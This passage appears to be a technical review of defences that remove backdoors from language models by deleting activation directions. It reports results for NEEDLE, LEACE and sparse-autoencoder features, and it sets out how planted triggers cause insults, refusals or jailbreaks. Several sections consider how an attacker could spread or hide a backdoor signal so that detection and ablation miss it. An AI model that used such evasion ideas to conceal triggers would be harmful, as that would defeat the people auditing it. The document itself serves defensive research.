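Suppose a matrix writes (5, 10), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and the first coordinate represents refusal. Plain orthogonalisation gives (−1.6, 1.2), which removes the backdoor component but also changes the refusal coordinate from 5 to −1.6. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8), which gives (5, −3.75). The backdoor component is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the refusal coordinate is still 5.

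Mean ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.67% on Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.0% on Qwen. The table gives the remaining ASR for each backdoor, in per cent.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Word | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | Word | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| API key in code | Word | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| API key in code | Year | 0.0 | 0.0 |

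Both models lost less than 1% on average on tests of general ability. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four defences based on fine-tuning. One of these, overwrite fine-tuning, also uses the trigger, training the model to give ordinary answers to triggered prompts. It left a mean ASR of about 29% on each model, mainly because it barely affected the code backdoors, where ASR stayed between 84% and 91.5%. Its training examples came from a general set of instructions, so the repair didn't carry over well to coding prompts.

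When Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on the Gemma insult backdoor with the word trigger, deleting the direction accounted for most of the reduction in ASR, and the extra steps mainly limited the harm to the model's safety. Orthogonalising against b alone left an ASR of 5.5%, compared with 3.0% for the full method. However, it raised the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method.

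Harmful responses still rose by 11.6 points when only the main refusal direction was preserved. For the insult backdoors on Gemma, the backdoor direction has an average cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the main refusal direction (1 would mean they coincide), but 0.40 with the space spanned by all four refusal directions. Checking only the main one would therefore have missed most of the overlap.

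These backdoors stand out clearly in the model's activations. At layer 30 of Gemma, the trigger for the insult backdoor moves activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. In the earlier worked example, a gap of 6 standard deviations was enough for spectral signatures to find the poison. An adaptive attacker would try to remove this signal, and Kim and colleagues say their tests do not cover "attacks deliberately designed to evade representation-based removal".

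Kim and colleagues conclude that a single direction can largely capture a backdoor, but NEEDLE computes a new direction for each layer, so it deletes up to 23 different vectors. Karayalçin and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by using one vector for the whole model.

### Why refusal backdoors are the hardest to remove

NEEDLE is designed to remove refusals that the trigger causes while preserving refusals of harmful requests. On Qwen, the average cosine similarity between the refusal backdoor's direction, b, and the four refusal directions is 0.86. The part of b outside the refusal directions then has length √(1 − 0.86²), or about 0.51. Cancelling the backdoor component without changing the refusal components would therefore require a change almost twice as large as the one plain orthogonalisation makes.

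The backdoor direction is also harder to estimate when the planted behaviour is a refusal. Comparing triggered and ordinary responses shows what the trigger does if the behaviour is an insult, but for a refusal it mostly shows the difference between refusing and answering. For these backdoors, Kim and colleagues therefore ran the same ordinary response through the model twice, once after the prompt with the trigger and once after the prompt without it. Because the response text is the same in both averages, any difference comes from the trigger.

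The remaining signal is much weaker. On Gemma, Kim and colleagues' measure of how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation is 100 to 10,000 times smaller for the refusal backdoor than for the insult backdoor. With the same number of prompts, a weaker signal gives a noisier estimate of the direction, and an edit along a slightly wrong direction leaves some of the backdoor in place. This probably contributes to the 15.5% that NEEDLE left on Qwen, although Kim and colleagues emphasise the overlap with ordinary refusal.

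Scoring errors can't explain much of it. Kim and colleagues count any reply containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "will not" as a refusal, but only 0.5% to 1.5% of Qwen's replies to untriggered prompts contained one.

Defenders can remove these backdoors if they accept more damage elsewhere. Overwrite fine-tuning reduced ASR to 0.5% on both of Qwen's refusal backdoors but raised the rate of harmful responses by 17 to 19 percentage points, compared with less than three for NEEDLE.

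### Using one direction against several backdoors

A defender who knows one trigger might be able to use its direction against backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They computed the mean-difference direction from a single backdoor and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations of models with other backdoors. Unlike directional ablation, this subtracts the same amount from every activation.

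Mahmoud and colleagues compared this direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. To choose features, they ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and recorded which features differed most between the two. They did this for three backdoors and kept the five features that ranked in the top ten for at least two of them.

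The table shows the reduction in ASR (%) from subtracting either the mean-difference direction or one of the two features that worked best on average. Each feature's number is its index in the autoencoder's dictionary.

| Backdoor | Mean-difference direction | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (complies with harmful requests) | 79.8 | 98 | 89 |
| Fixed threatening message | 62.0 | 8 | 97 |
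| Refusal | 77.0 | 44 | 100 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 39.4 | 79 | 81 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 0.0 | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 1.9 | 42 | 5 |

The 79.8% for the jailbreak backdoor may not show transfer. Mahmoud and colleagues used the jailbreak backdoor as the source in their detection experiments. If they did the same here, they tested the direction on the backdoor it came from, and the best evidence of transfer is the 77.0% for the refusal backdoor.

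Subtracting the direction had no effect on the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning, but adding it to clean prompts produced the planted behaviour 61% of the time. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour even when the trigger doesn't rely on it. Ablating the direction removes the backdoor only if the trigger does rely on it, so a test that only adds the direction can make ablation look more promising than it is.

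Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the sparse features give more precise control. The comparison partly favours the features, because a reader can pick the best of five for each backdoor after seeing the results but has only one mean-difference direction. Over the six backdoors in the table, the two features shown reduce ASR by about 61% and 62% on average, compared with 43% for the mean-difference direction. The other three average about 42%, 39% and 18%. A defender who had to choose a feature in advance might do no better than with the mean-difference direction.

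Finding the features also requires a clean version of the model and an existing autoencoder that fits it. Many defenders who download a finished model have neither.

The five shared features did not reliably suppress another type of backdoor, in which training had linked the year 2027 with Israel. When a prompt mentioned 2027, the model favoured answers related to Israel, even to unrelated questions. Only two features reliably suppressed this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. Nobody had designed this backdoor to avoid the shared features, so a defence that relies on them can miss a backdoor just because it works differently. Mahmoud and colleagues leave tests against adaptive attackers to later work.

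### When ablation fails without an attacker

Ablation can also fail because of the geometry of a model's activations. Dang and Ngo (2026) studied this in *Centered Ablation* by ablating refusal directions at only the last layer of eight chat models. They did not test backdoors. After ablation, Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B produced repetitive nonsense on half of its prompts.

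At the last layer, they could work out exactly what ablation does. The model turns its final activation h into a score for every possible next token. Ablating a direction u changes these scores by

−√d × cos(h, u) × f

where d is the number of entries in h and f is a fixed list of how strongly u raises or lowers each token's score. (There is also a rescaling, which doesn't affect which token comes first.) The size of the change depends on the angle between h and u, measured from the origin.

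That causes trouble because last-layer activations have a large component in common. If u overlaps with this component, ablating u also changes the activations on ordinary text.

A small example shows both problems. Let the first coordinate be the common component and the second be the refusal component. Suppose activations average (10, 0) on harmless prompts and (6, 8) on harmful ones. The difference is (−4, 8), so the normalised mean-difference direction is about (−0.45, 0.89). Ablating it moves both averages to (8, 4). The refusal component therefore falls only from 8 to 4 on harmful prompts, and rises from 0 to 4 on harmless ones.

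Dang and Ngo correct this by removing the common component from the direction before ablating. In the example, the corrected direction is (0, 1). Harmless activations then stay at (10, 0), and harmful ones move to (6, 0), which removes their refusal component entirely.

The correction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 10.3% to 56.7% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 33.6% to 62.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, the share of degenerate text fell from 50% to 1%, but the model still answered only about 14% of the harmful requests. It no longer opened with a refusal, but often avoided the request a few words later.

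Removing emotional tone was much less effective. Even with the correction, last-layer ablation at normal strength barely changed how happy, sad, angry or afraid the text sounded. Dang and Ngo conclude that ablation at this layer can control behaviour that depends on a few tokens, but only weakens behaviour spread over a whole text. If the same holds for backdoors, a planted insult should be easier to remove this way than a subtle slant in tone.

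The exact formula applies only to the last layer, but weight orthogonalisation changes many layers, so these failure rates don't carry over directly. Still, NEEDLE's second step makes nearly the same correction by removing the component along the average ordinary activation. Kim and colleagues' results therefore come from a corrected direction, while Karayalçin and colleagues used an uncorrected one.

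Scoring can hide this kind of failure. Dang and Ngo gave the same 120 degenerate outputs from Gemma-2-9B to two standard safety classifiers. One classified 1.7% of them as harmful and the other 98.3%. Similarly, a backdoor test that searches for a fixed insult would count nonsense as a successful removal, so readers need to check ASR alongside a measure of whether the model still writes normally.

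Researchers who report that an adaptive backdoor survives ablation should therefore apply the same ablation to an ordinary backdoor in the same base model. If the ordinary backdoor survives too, the cause may be the model's geometry rather than anything the attacker did.

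## If triggered and clean activations cannot be told apart, can ablation still work?

A detector needs a difference between triggered and clean activations, while ablation needs a direction that mediates the planted behaviour. The two don't have to coincide, but they usually do in an ordinary backdoor, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues could delete most of their backdoors with directions computed from averages.

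### Two small cases

A model's activations at some layer could have two coordinates. The first varies with the ordinary content of the input. The second is 0 on every clean input and either +1 or −1, equally often, on triggered inputs. Later layers compute the absolute value of the second coordinate and produce the planted behaviour when it is 1.

The second coordinate averages 0 in both groups, so the means agree and there is no true mean-difference direction. A defender working from a sample will still find one, because two sample averages almost never match exactly. Suppose the defender uses 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, and the model has 4,096 coordinates instead of two, with all the others varying independently with standard deviation 1. The sampling errors then add up to a vector about 9 long, with a component of only about 0.1 along the coordinate the backdoor uses, so ablating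 this direction leaves the backdoor working.

Ablating the right coordinate removes the backdoor completely. The triggered activations (x, +1) and (x, −1) both become (x, 0), which is what the model would have computed without the trigger, and clean activations don't change. Averages can't reveal which coordinate to ablate, but other statistics might. The coordinate's variance is 0 on clean inputs and 1 on triggered ones, which a method like SPECTRE could detect.

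Now suppose the trigger also sets a third coordinate to 5, and no later layer reads that coordinate. A linear probe easily detects the trigger, and the mean-difference direction points along the third coordinate. Ablating that direction stops the probe from detecting the trigger but does not change the behaviour, which still depends on the second coordinate.

This example depends on the causal signal averaging out. If the trigger had shifted the second coordinate by a constant amount, the mean-difference direction would have included that shift, and ablation would have removed the shifts in both coordinates. A probe's weights are less dependable because they can be large on the most conspicuous axis and near zero on the others.

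### Features that detect and features that control

Both cases have counterparts in real models. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the models continue in French, and another phrase makes them continue in German.

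The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at several places in the networks and looked for features that fire on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Then they switched features off and measured how much less often the model changed language. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the residual stream were more useful.

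Even within one layer, detection scores were poor predictors of how much switching off features would change the model's behaviour. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, two kinds of autoencoder trained on text rich in triggers both produced perfect detectors of the French trigger. Switching off the candidate features lowered the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points with one kind of autoencoder, but by at most 6 with the other.

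An ablation may fail because the model never uses the feature, in which case the defender has to look elsewhere, or because the model also gets the same information from other copies of the signal, which the defender has to delete too. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Probes for ordinary concepts show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features in Gemma-2-9B in two ways: by how much they contributed to a true/false probe, and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also found little overlap in two smaller models.

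Conversely, a probe can find nothing at a point that the backdoor depends on. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered prompts as English, even though the model was about to write French. When the researchers corrupted the activation at the last token position in any of these layers, the model no longer switched language, though the corruption also harmed its other abilities.

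Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that distinguishes French from English. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak, because the French direction is unstable in those layers. Their probes also tested for French rather than for the trigger. Antoun and colleagues found features at layer 26 that detected the French trigger with an F1 of up to 0.96, so a defender who searched for the trigger could still detect it there.

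### How well can a reliable backdoor hide?

If a backdoor works, its triggered and clean activations can't be completely alike, because no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) use the same principle in *LEACE* when they note that a model's output can't have more information about a concept than its hidden states do.

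Let H be the activations at one layer, at all token positions of the prompt. The first output token depends only on H and on sampling randomness. For any value h of H, let φ(h) be the probability that the remaining layers, starting from h, produce the first token of the planted behaviour, such as the opening word of a fixed insult. If the behaviour begins on 99% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones, φ averages 0.99 over the triggered activations and 0.01 over the clean ones.

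The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their averages that any function with values from 0 to 1 can produce. Since φ is one such function,

TV(H_triggered, H_clean) ≥ 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98

Given equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, the best possible test at each layer would therefore classify at least 99% of them correctly. The attacker can lower this bound only by making the backdoor less reliable or by letting the behaviour appear on clean prompts.

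If both groups were bell-shaped with the same spread, the bound would require their means to differ by about 4.7 standard deviations along the direction that separates them best. A defender with enough data would have little trouble finding a gap that large. But the groups may have other shapes. In the example with +1 and −1, the total variation distance is 1 even though the means are equal.

The bound guarantees that a good test exists, but the test may be nonlinear, and a defender may not be able to find it. One such test is φ, which the defender could compute by running the rest of the model, but only after deciding which outputs count as the planted behaviour. Belrose and colleagues observe that activations could in the worst case encode a concept cryptographically, so that nobody could practically decode it. A backdoor can't hide its signal quite that well, because the model's later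 layers have to decode it in a single pass.

### Where the signal can be missing

The bound applies to all token positions taken together and can fail when applied to a single position. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent coin flips that also works here. Suppose one position holds a random bit, and a second holds the same bit on clean prompts and the opposite bit on triggered ones. Each position on its own looks like a fair coin with or without the trigger, but a later layer that compares the two can detect the trigger every time.

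The French backdoor also spreads its signal over several positions in the early layers. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with noise, then restored the original activations at chosen places. Restoring all the trigger positions recovered almost all of the effect, even at the earliest layer. Restoring only the last position recovered little in the earliest layers and much more after layers 3 to 7, where attention gathers the trigger's pieces into that position. A defender who examined only the last position in the earliest layers could have missed a signal already present in the prompt.

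A backdoor can also get around the bound if its behaviour starts later in the reply. As a transformer writes each new token, every layer reads information that it computed for the prompt and stored in a cache. A model could therefore keep the trigger's signal in layer 3's cache, cancel it in the residual stream before layer 20, and use the cached copy only at the fifth word of the reply. The prompt's activations at layer 20 might then contain no trace of the trigger, even though the backdoor always works.

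A defender could deal with this by including the cached states of all earlier layers in the comparison, or by continuing to record layer 20 while the model writes. With continued recording, the same argument applies at the token where the planted behaviour begins, because the model's next choice again depends only on layer 20's activations at all the positions so far.

### Why classifiers escape the limit

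The bound concerns inputs on which the model behaves differently. Qi and colleagues, however, define latent separability by comparing poisoned images with clean images of the target class, and the model gives both the same label.

Suppose a trigger makes a model classify 99% of dogs as cats, and the model classifies 95% of clean cats correctly. The lower bound on the distance between triggered dogs and clean cats is then only 0.99 − 0.95 = 0.04, so an attacker could in principle make the two groups almost identical at a late layer. But if the model mistakes 1% of clean dogs for cats, the lower bound on the distance between triggered and clean dogs is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

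Ablation can still disable a perfectly hidden trigger, but it can also remove the model's ability to tell classes apart. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is evidence for a cat, its second is evidence for a dog, and the model picks the larger. Clean cats are at (4, 0) and clean dogs at (0, 4). A perfectly hidden trigger moves dogs to (4, 0). The difference between triggered and clean dogs is (4, −4), and ablating that direction moves all three groups to (2, 2). The trigger then has no effect, but the model can no longer tell cats from dogs, because the deleted direction contained only the evidence that distinguishes them.

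Karayalçin and colleagues' TrojanNN model, which seemed to lose its target class after the edit, may be a milder natural case.

Ablation may still work at an earlier layer. A picture of a dog with a trigger is different from a picture of a cat, and the attacker can't change that. The network has to make their activations alike gradually, and the data-processing inequality implies that the distance between the two groups can't grow from one layer to the next. Before that distance reaches zero, the activations contain a mark of the trigger that is not yet evidence for a cat. Deleting that mark could leave the model able to recognise cats, if a few directions are enough to capture it.

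### A trigger that makes harmful requests look harmless

A language model doesn't strictly have a target class, but for a backdoor that switches off refusals, answering the request is close to one. The requests that the model normally answers correspond to the clean cats.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted such backdoors in two chat models of about seven billion parameters. They compared activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. At layer 1 of the Llama model, activations on triggered harmful requests were similar to those on other harmful requests. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved closer to those on harmless requests, and at layer 31 they had a higher cosine similarity to harmless requests than to harmful requests without the trigger. The attacks included no step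 meant to produce this shift. The backdoor probably works by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, so that the model answers it.

The drift creates a problem for ablation. If triggered harmful requests had the same activations as harmless ones, the trigger would shift activations by the difference between harmless and harmful requests. That shift is Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction with its sign reversed, and ablation removes a direction regardless of sign. Ablating it would therefore be abliteration. The model would probably answer harmful requests with or without the trigger, so attack success might not fall at all.

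In practice, triggered and clean activations overlap only partially. They can look alike overall while a small part of the network still controls the backdoor. Li and colleagues identified and weakened neurons that respond unusually to triggered requests. They report that changing 0.1% of the neurons cut ASR by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, which kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance.

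The method for choosing neurons leaves some doubt about what the ablation removed. It compares a neuron's average activation on triggered requests with the midpoint between its averages on harmless and harmful ones. If a neuron averages 10 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, the midpoint is 5. An average of 10 on triggered requests then looks excessive, even though the neuron responds the same way to harmless requests. Weakening such neurons might lower attack success by making the model more likely to refuse. The small loss in ordinary performance suggests that this side effect was limited.

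### Comparing an input with itself

A defender who knows the trigger can make a comparison that overlapping groups don't spoil. They run the model on the same input with and without the trigger and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ(x) = h(x with trigger) − h(x)

Xu and colleagues used this comparison to find neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, even after attacks designed to make activations inseparable. The comparison still works when triggered activations resemble those of another class. By a standard result, however the members of two distributions are paired, the share of pairs that differ is at least the total variation distance between the distributions. If the distance between activations with and without the trigger is 0.98, the trigger must change the activations of at least 98% of inputs.

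*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses such pairs to define a backdoor direction for image classifiers, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did. After a repair, the defender can recompute the direction to see how the trigger now shifts the activations.

Pairing also reduces noise. For a coordinate with standard deviation 1, the difference between the triggered and clean averages, each taken over 100 inputs, has a typical error of about 0.14 if the two sets of inputs are unrelated. If they are the same inputs with and without the trigger, and the paired values have a correlation of 0.99, the error falls to about 0.014. This can reveal a backdoor that shifts the average only slightly.

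In Kim and colleagues' experiments with refusal backdoors on Gemma, activations on triggered prompts extended as far into the refusal directions as activations on harmful requests. The model refuses in both cases, so its output alone gives little reason to expect the two groups to differ. Comparing paired prompts still gave a backdoor direction that separated them. After the edit, activations on triggered prompts returned to the cluster of ordinary ones, while those on harmful requests kept their refusal component.

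The defender may not need the exact trigger. When Li and colleagues tested fragments of their triggers, many still worked. On the Llama model, "Current year: 2024" worked 66% of the time and "year: 2024" worked 60% of the time. Fragments were less reliable on Qwen, where the last three letters of the trigger word "BadMagic" worked 6% of the time, compared with 50% for the whole word.

Averaging the paired differences still fails when the trigger adds +1 to the second coordinate for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, because the differences, (0, +1) and (0, −1), average to zero. But they all lie along the second coordinate, so a singular value decomposition of the uncentred differences finds that direction. Taking differences within pairs removes the ordinary variation between inputs, which hid the trigger's effect in the unpaired comparison.

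Paired differences show everything the trigger changes, including axes that the model never uses. To find out which changes matter, the defender has to intervene. Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. The last layer's MLP accounted for about 62% of the French backdoor's effect, while no single attention head in the early layers they examined accounted for more than about 3%.

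A defender can test a direction r in the same spirit, by giving the triggered activation h_t the component that the same input has without the trigger, where its activation is h_c:

h′ = h_t + r rᵀ(h_c − h_t)

If the behaviour stops, r mediates it for those inputs. Unlike ablation, this test sets the component to a value that the model produces in normal use. If the behaviour continues, r alone does not mediate it, but r may still do so jointly with other directions.

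### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose and colleagues studied how to remove a concept from activations while changing them as little as possible. They prove that no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept. Here the concept is whether the trigger is present, so triggered and clean activations must have the same mean. The result holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes.

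Half of the proof is short. For a convex loss, a predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if it always gave its average prediction for that group. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, these average predictions are the same, so the predictor can do no better than a single fixed prediction.

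Ablating the exact mean-difference direction at a layer makes the means equal, so it meets this condition too. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is the edit that meets it with the smallest average squared change. It rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, removes the component along the rescaled mean difference, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups whose means differ by δ, with overall mean μ and covariance Σ, the result is

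h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a linear estimate of how strongly the trigger's signal is present, and LEACE subtracts that amount along δ.

Suppose an activation (a, b) has two coordinates that average 0 overall, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8, and the trigger shifts a by 1. The best linear probe uses a − 0.8b, because subtracting 0.8b removes some of the variation in a that is unrelated to the trigger. The table compares three edits.

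| Edit | Activation after the edit | Remaining gap between means | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the mean-difference direction | (0, b) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ablate the probe's direction | (0.39a + 0.49b, 0.49a + 0.61b) | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| LEACE | (0.8b, b) | 0 | 0.36 |

Ablating the probe's direction stops that probe from detecting the trigger but leaves more than half of the gap between triggered and clean activations, so a new probe would find the trigger again. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that this kind of ablation changed a pretrained model's behaviour without erasing the information. A fall in attack success rate after such an ablation therefore doesn't show that triggered and clean activations can no longer be told apart.

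LEACE moves both groups' averages to the overall average rather than to zero. In the earlier example with averages of 4 and 10, both groups would end up averaging 7 if they were equally large. A defender repairing a backdoor would prefer 4, the clean average, and can get that by changing the constant in the edit.

Linear erasure can change a nonlinear model's behaviour. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, because every edit changes the activations in later layers. In a separate test on BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes for it worked best on earlier layers.

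The guarantee has several gaps that matter for backdoors. One is that it covers only the data used to fit the edit. For new data, He and colleagues show that when the signal is strong, the squared difference that remains grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. Belrose and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens for a model with 4,096 coordinates, a ratio of about 0.001. For the same model, 100 prompts with one activation from each would give a ratio of about 41.

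Triggered and clean activations can also have the same mean overall but different means within groups of prompts. If the trigger shifts activations by +1 on coding prompts and by −1 on all others, and the two kinds are equally common, the shifts cancel in the average. A probe applied only to coding prompts would still detect the trigger. This kind of leak occurred with face attributes in all four image encoders that He and colleagues tested. Their remedy removes the difference within each group, which means removing at most two directions for two groups. A defender could likewise compute a backdoor direction for each type of prompt.

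The largest gap in linear erasure is nonlinear information. When the trigger adds +1 or −1 equally often, the triggered and clean means already match, so LEACE changes nothing and the backdoor survives. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way, which is what an adaptive attacker would want. They also conjecture that no general edit can stop every nonlinear function from recovering a concept without damaging other information. A defender has an easier task, since the edit only has to stop the rest of the model from recovering the concept, and the defender can run the model on triggered inputs to see whether the planted behaviour still appears.

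## Can a backdoor be spread over too many directions to delete?

Directional ablation removes a backdoor most easily when the trigger shifts every activation in the same direction, so an attacker who expects ablation might try to spread the backdoor out. Researchers use "spread" (or "distributed") in at least four senses. A backdoor may involve many neurons, many attention heads, or many layers and token positions, or it may use a direction that changes from one input to the next. Some of these kinds of backdoor are much harder than others to remove by deleting directions.

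### Many neurons

A shift spread over many neurons can still lie along a single direction. Suppose a trigger adds 0.1 to each of 4,096 neurons on every input. A defender who deletes 400 neurons leaves 90% of that shift in place and also loses whatever else those neurons did. Ablating the direction (1/64, 1/64, …, 1/64) removes the whole shift and takes away only one of the 4,096 dimensions.

Spreading a backdoor over many neurons is a response to pruning. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that removing between 68% and 82% of the neurons disabled backdoors in three networks, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced SSBA, an attack that gives each image its own faint trigger. With 60% of neurons pruned, SSBA's attack success rate on ImageNet was still above 95%, while that of an ordinary blended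 trigger had fallen below 10%.

Karayalçin and colleagues removed SSBA from one of their CIFAR-100 vision transformers by orthogonalising the weights against a single vector, which reduced the ASR from 98.0% to 0.1%. The edited model correctly classified 73.6% of triggered images and 82.8% of clean ones. The pruning and ablation results come from different models and datasets, so they can't be compared directly, but they show that resistance to pruning is poor evidence of resistance to ablation. The same caution applies to Grond, the attack by Xu and colleagues.

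### Many attention heads

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which independently take information from earlier tokens and add their outputs to the residual stream. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the same vector, disabling one head leaves 90% of the signal, but ablating the vector's direction removes all ten contributions.

Some backdoors depend more on individual attention heads than others. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), removing the selectivity of single heads in critical layers cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that PURE, a defence that prunes heads, works well against word triggers but less well against sentence triggers. Triggers based on syntax or style have no single word for a head to focus on.

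The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon's French backdoor, whose trigger is a three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues found that in the 8-billion-parameter model, no single head in layers 3 to 6 accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20% to 25%. They describe the trigger as the joint work of about ten heads, but that leaves most of the effect unexplained, so the effect must depend on more heads than that or on heads acting in combination.

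The heads seem to assemble each Latin word and then add the words together. When the researchers rearranged the three words, the trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five new orders, compared with 98.9% in the original order. Completely reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%. Shuffling the word-pieces across word boundaries mostly stopped the trigger from working, and no head then had a noticeable effect.

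The signal ends up at the last token, however many heads build it. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the activations at the trigger's earlier tokens made little difference. Corrupting them at the last token removed about 95% of the effect, even with a gentler method that used common English words instead of random noise.

A defender who prunes heads would therefore have to find many of them, but one who edits the residual stream can work on a single vector. Kulumba and colleagues replaced all 4,096 coordinates of that vector at once, so their experiment doesn't show whether the trigger uses one direction or many.

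### Does the trigger have its own circuit?

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers separately from the direction that marks ordinary French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the same family of models. It reports that the trigger reuses the components that normally determine the output language.

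They compared two sets of heads in Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. To find "trigger heads", they ran English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the target language. To find "language heads", they did the same with trigger-free passages in the target language and in English.

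The top ten heads from each set had between three and six heads in common across models and languages. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with an index below 0.01 expected by chance.

The two studies mostly describe different stages of the same process. Both find that the trigger's representation forms early. Kulumba and colleagues place this in layers 3 to 7 of 32, and Lasnier and colleagues place it at 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. The clearest shared heads for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where language probes fail to classify the triggered prompts as French. Kulumba and colleagues also agree that the final layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

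Kulumba and colleagues found that attention contributed little in the late layers, apart from an unstable effect at layer 17, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found heads that stood out there. They used different baselines and scores, which may explain the difference. Triggered prompts and ordinary text that share a head don't necessarily share a direction, because one head can write different vectors on different inputs. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the cosine similarity between its average output on triggered prompts and on ordinary text in the same language ranged from 0.13 to 0.80.

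For ablation, the depth of the edit probably matters more than the number of heads. If the trigger's signal is separate from ordinary French in the middle layers, a defender could delete it there and leave the model's French intact. A later edit would be more likely to damage the model's French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German both with and without the trigger. For French, they saw no clear effect in the two larger models, perhaps because these models were trained on so much French that they default to it. Lasnier and colleagues warn that naive ablation could harm general abilities. Neither study tested this by deleting a trigger direction.

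### Many layers and positions

Repeating the same direction across layers and token positions does not by itself protect a backdoor, because a defender can ablate that direction at all of them. If the direction changes with depth, the defender needs a different vector for each layer, as in NEEDLE.

Editing more layers can do more damage to a model's general ability. When Kim and colleagues extended NEEDLE to all of Gemma's layers, ASR for the insult backdoor with the word trigger fell from 3% to zero, but the loss of general ability rose from 0.21% to 4.05%. The shift in next-token probabilities on clean prompts, measured by KL divergence, also rose, from 0.05 to 0.22. But the side effect on safety was smaller, with harmful responses increasing by 2.1 percentage points instead of 5.8.

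Directions can also vary by position. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one vector for the class token and another that joins the separate shifts at every image patch. Adding the class-token vector to clean images sent 67.6% of them to the attacker's class on average, compared with 93.7% for the joint vector. The joint vector also changes more of the activation, which may explain part of the difference. A defender can store a vector for each patch because images have a fixed layout. For prompts, which vary in length, it would make more sense to index the vectors by distance from the trigger.

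### A different direction for each input

The harder case is a trigger that shifts different inputs in different directions at the same layer and position. Suppose the trigger always causes a shift of length s, along one of m perpendicular directions e₁, …, e_m, and that each direction is used by equally many inputs. The mean-difference direction is then

r = (e₁ + … + e_m)/√m

An input that uses e₁ has a component of only s/√m along r. Ablation subtracts that component, which leaves

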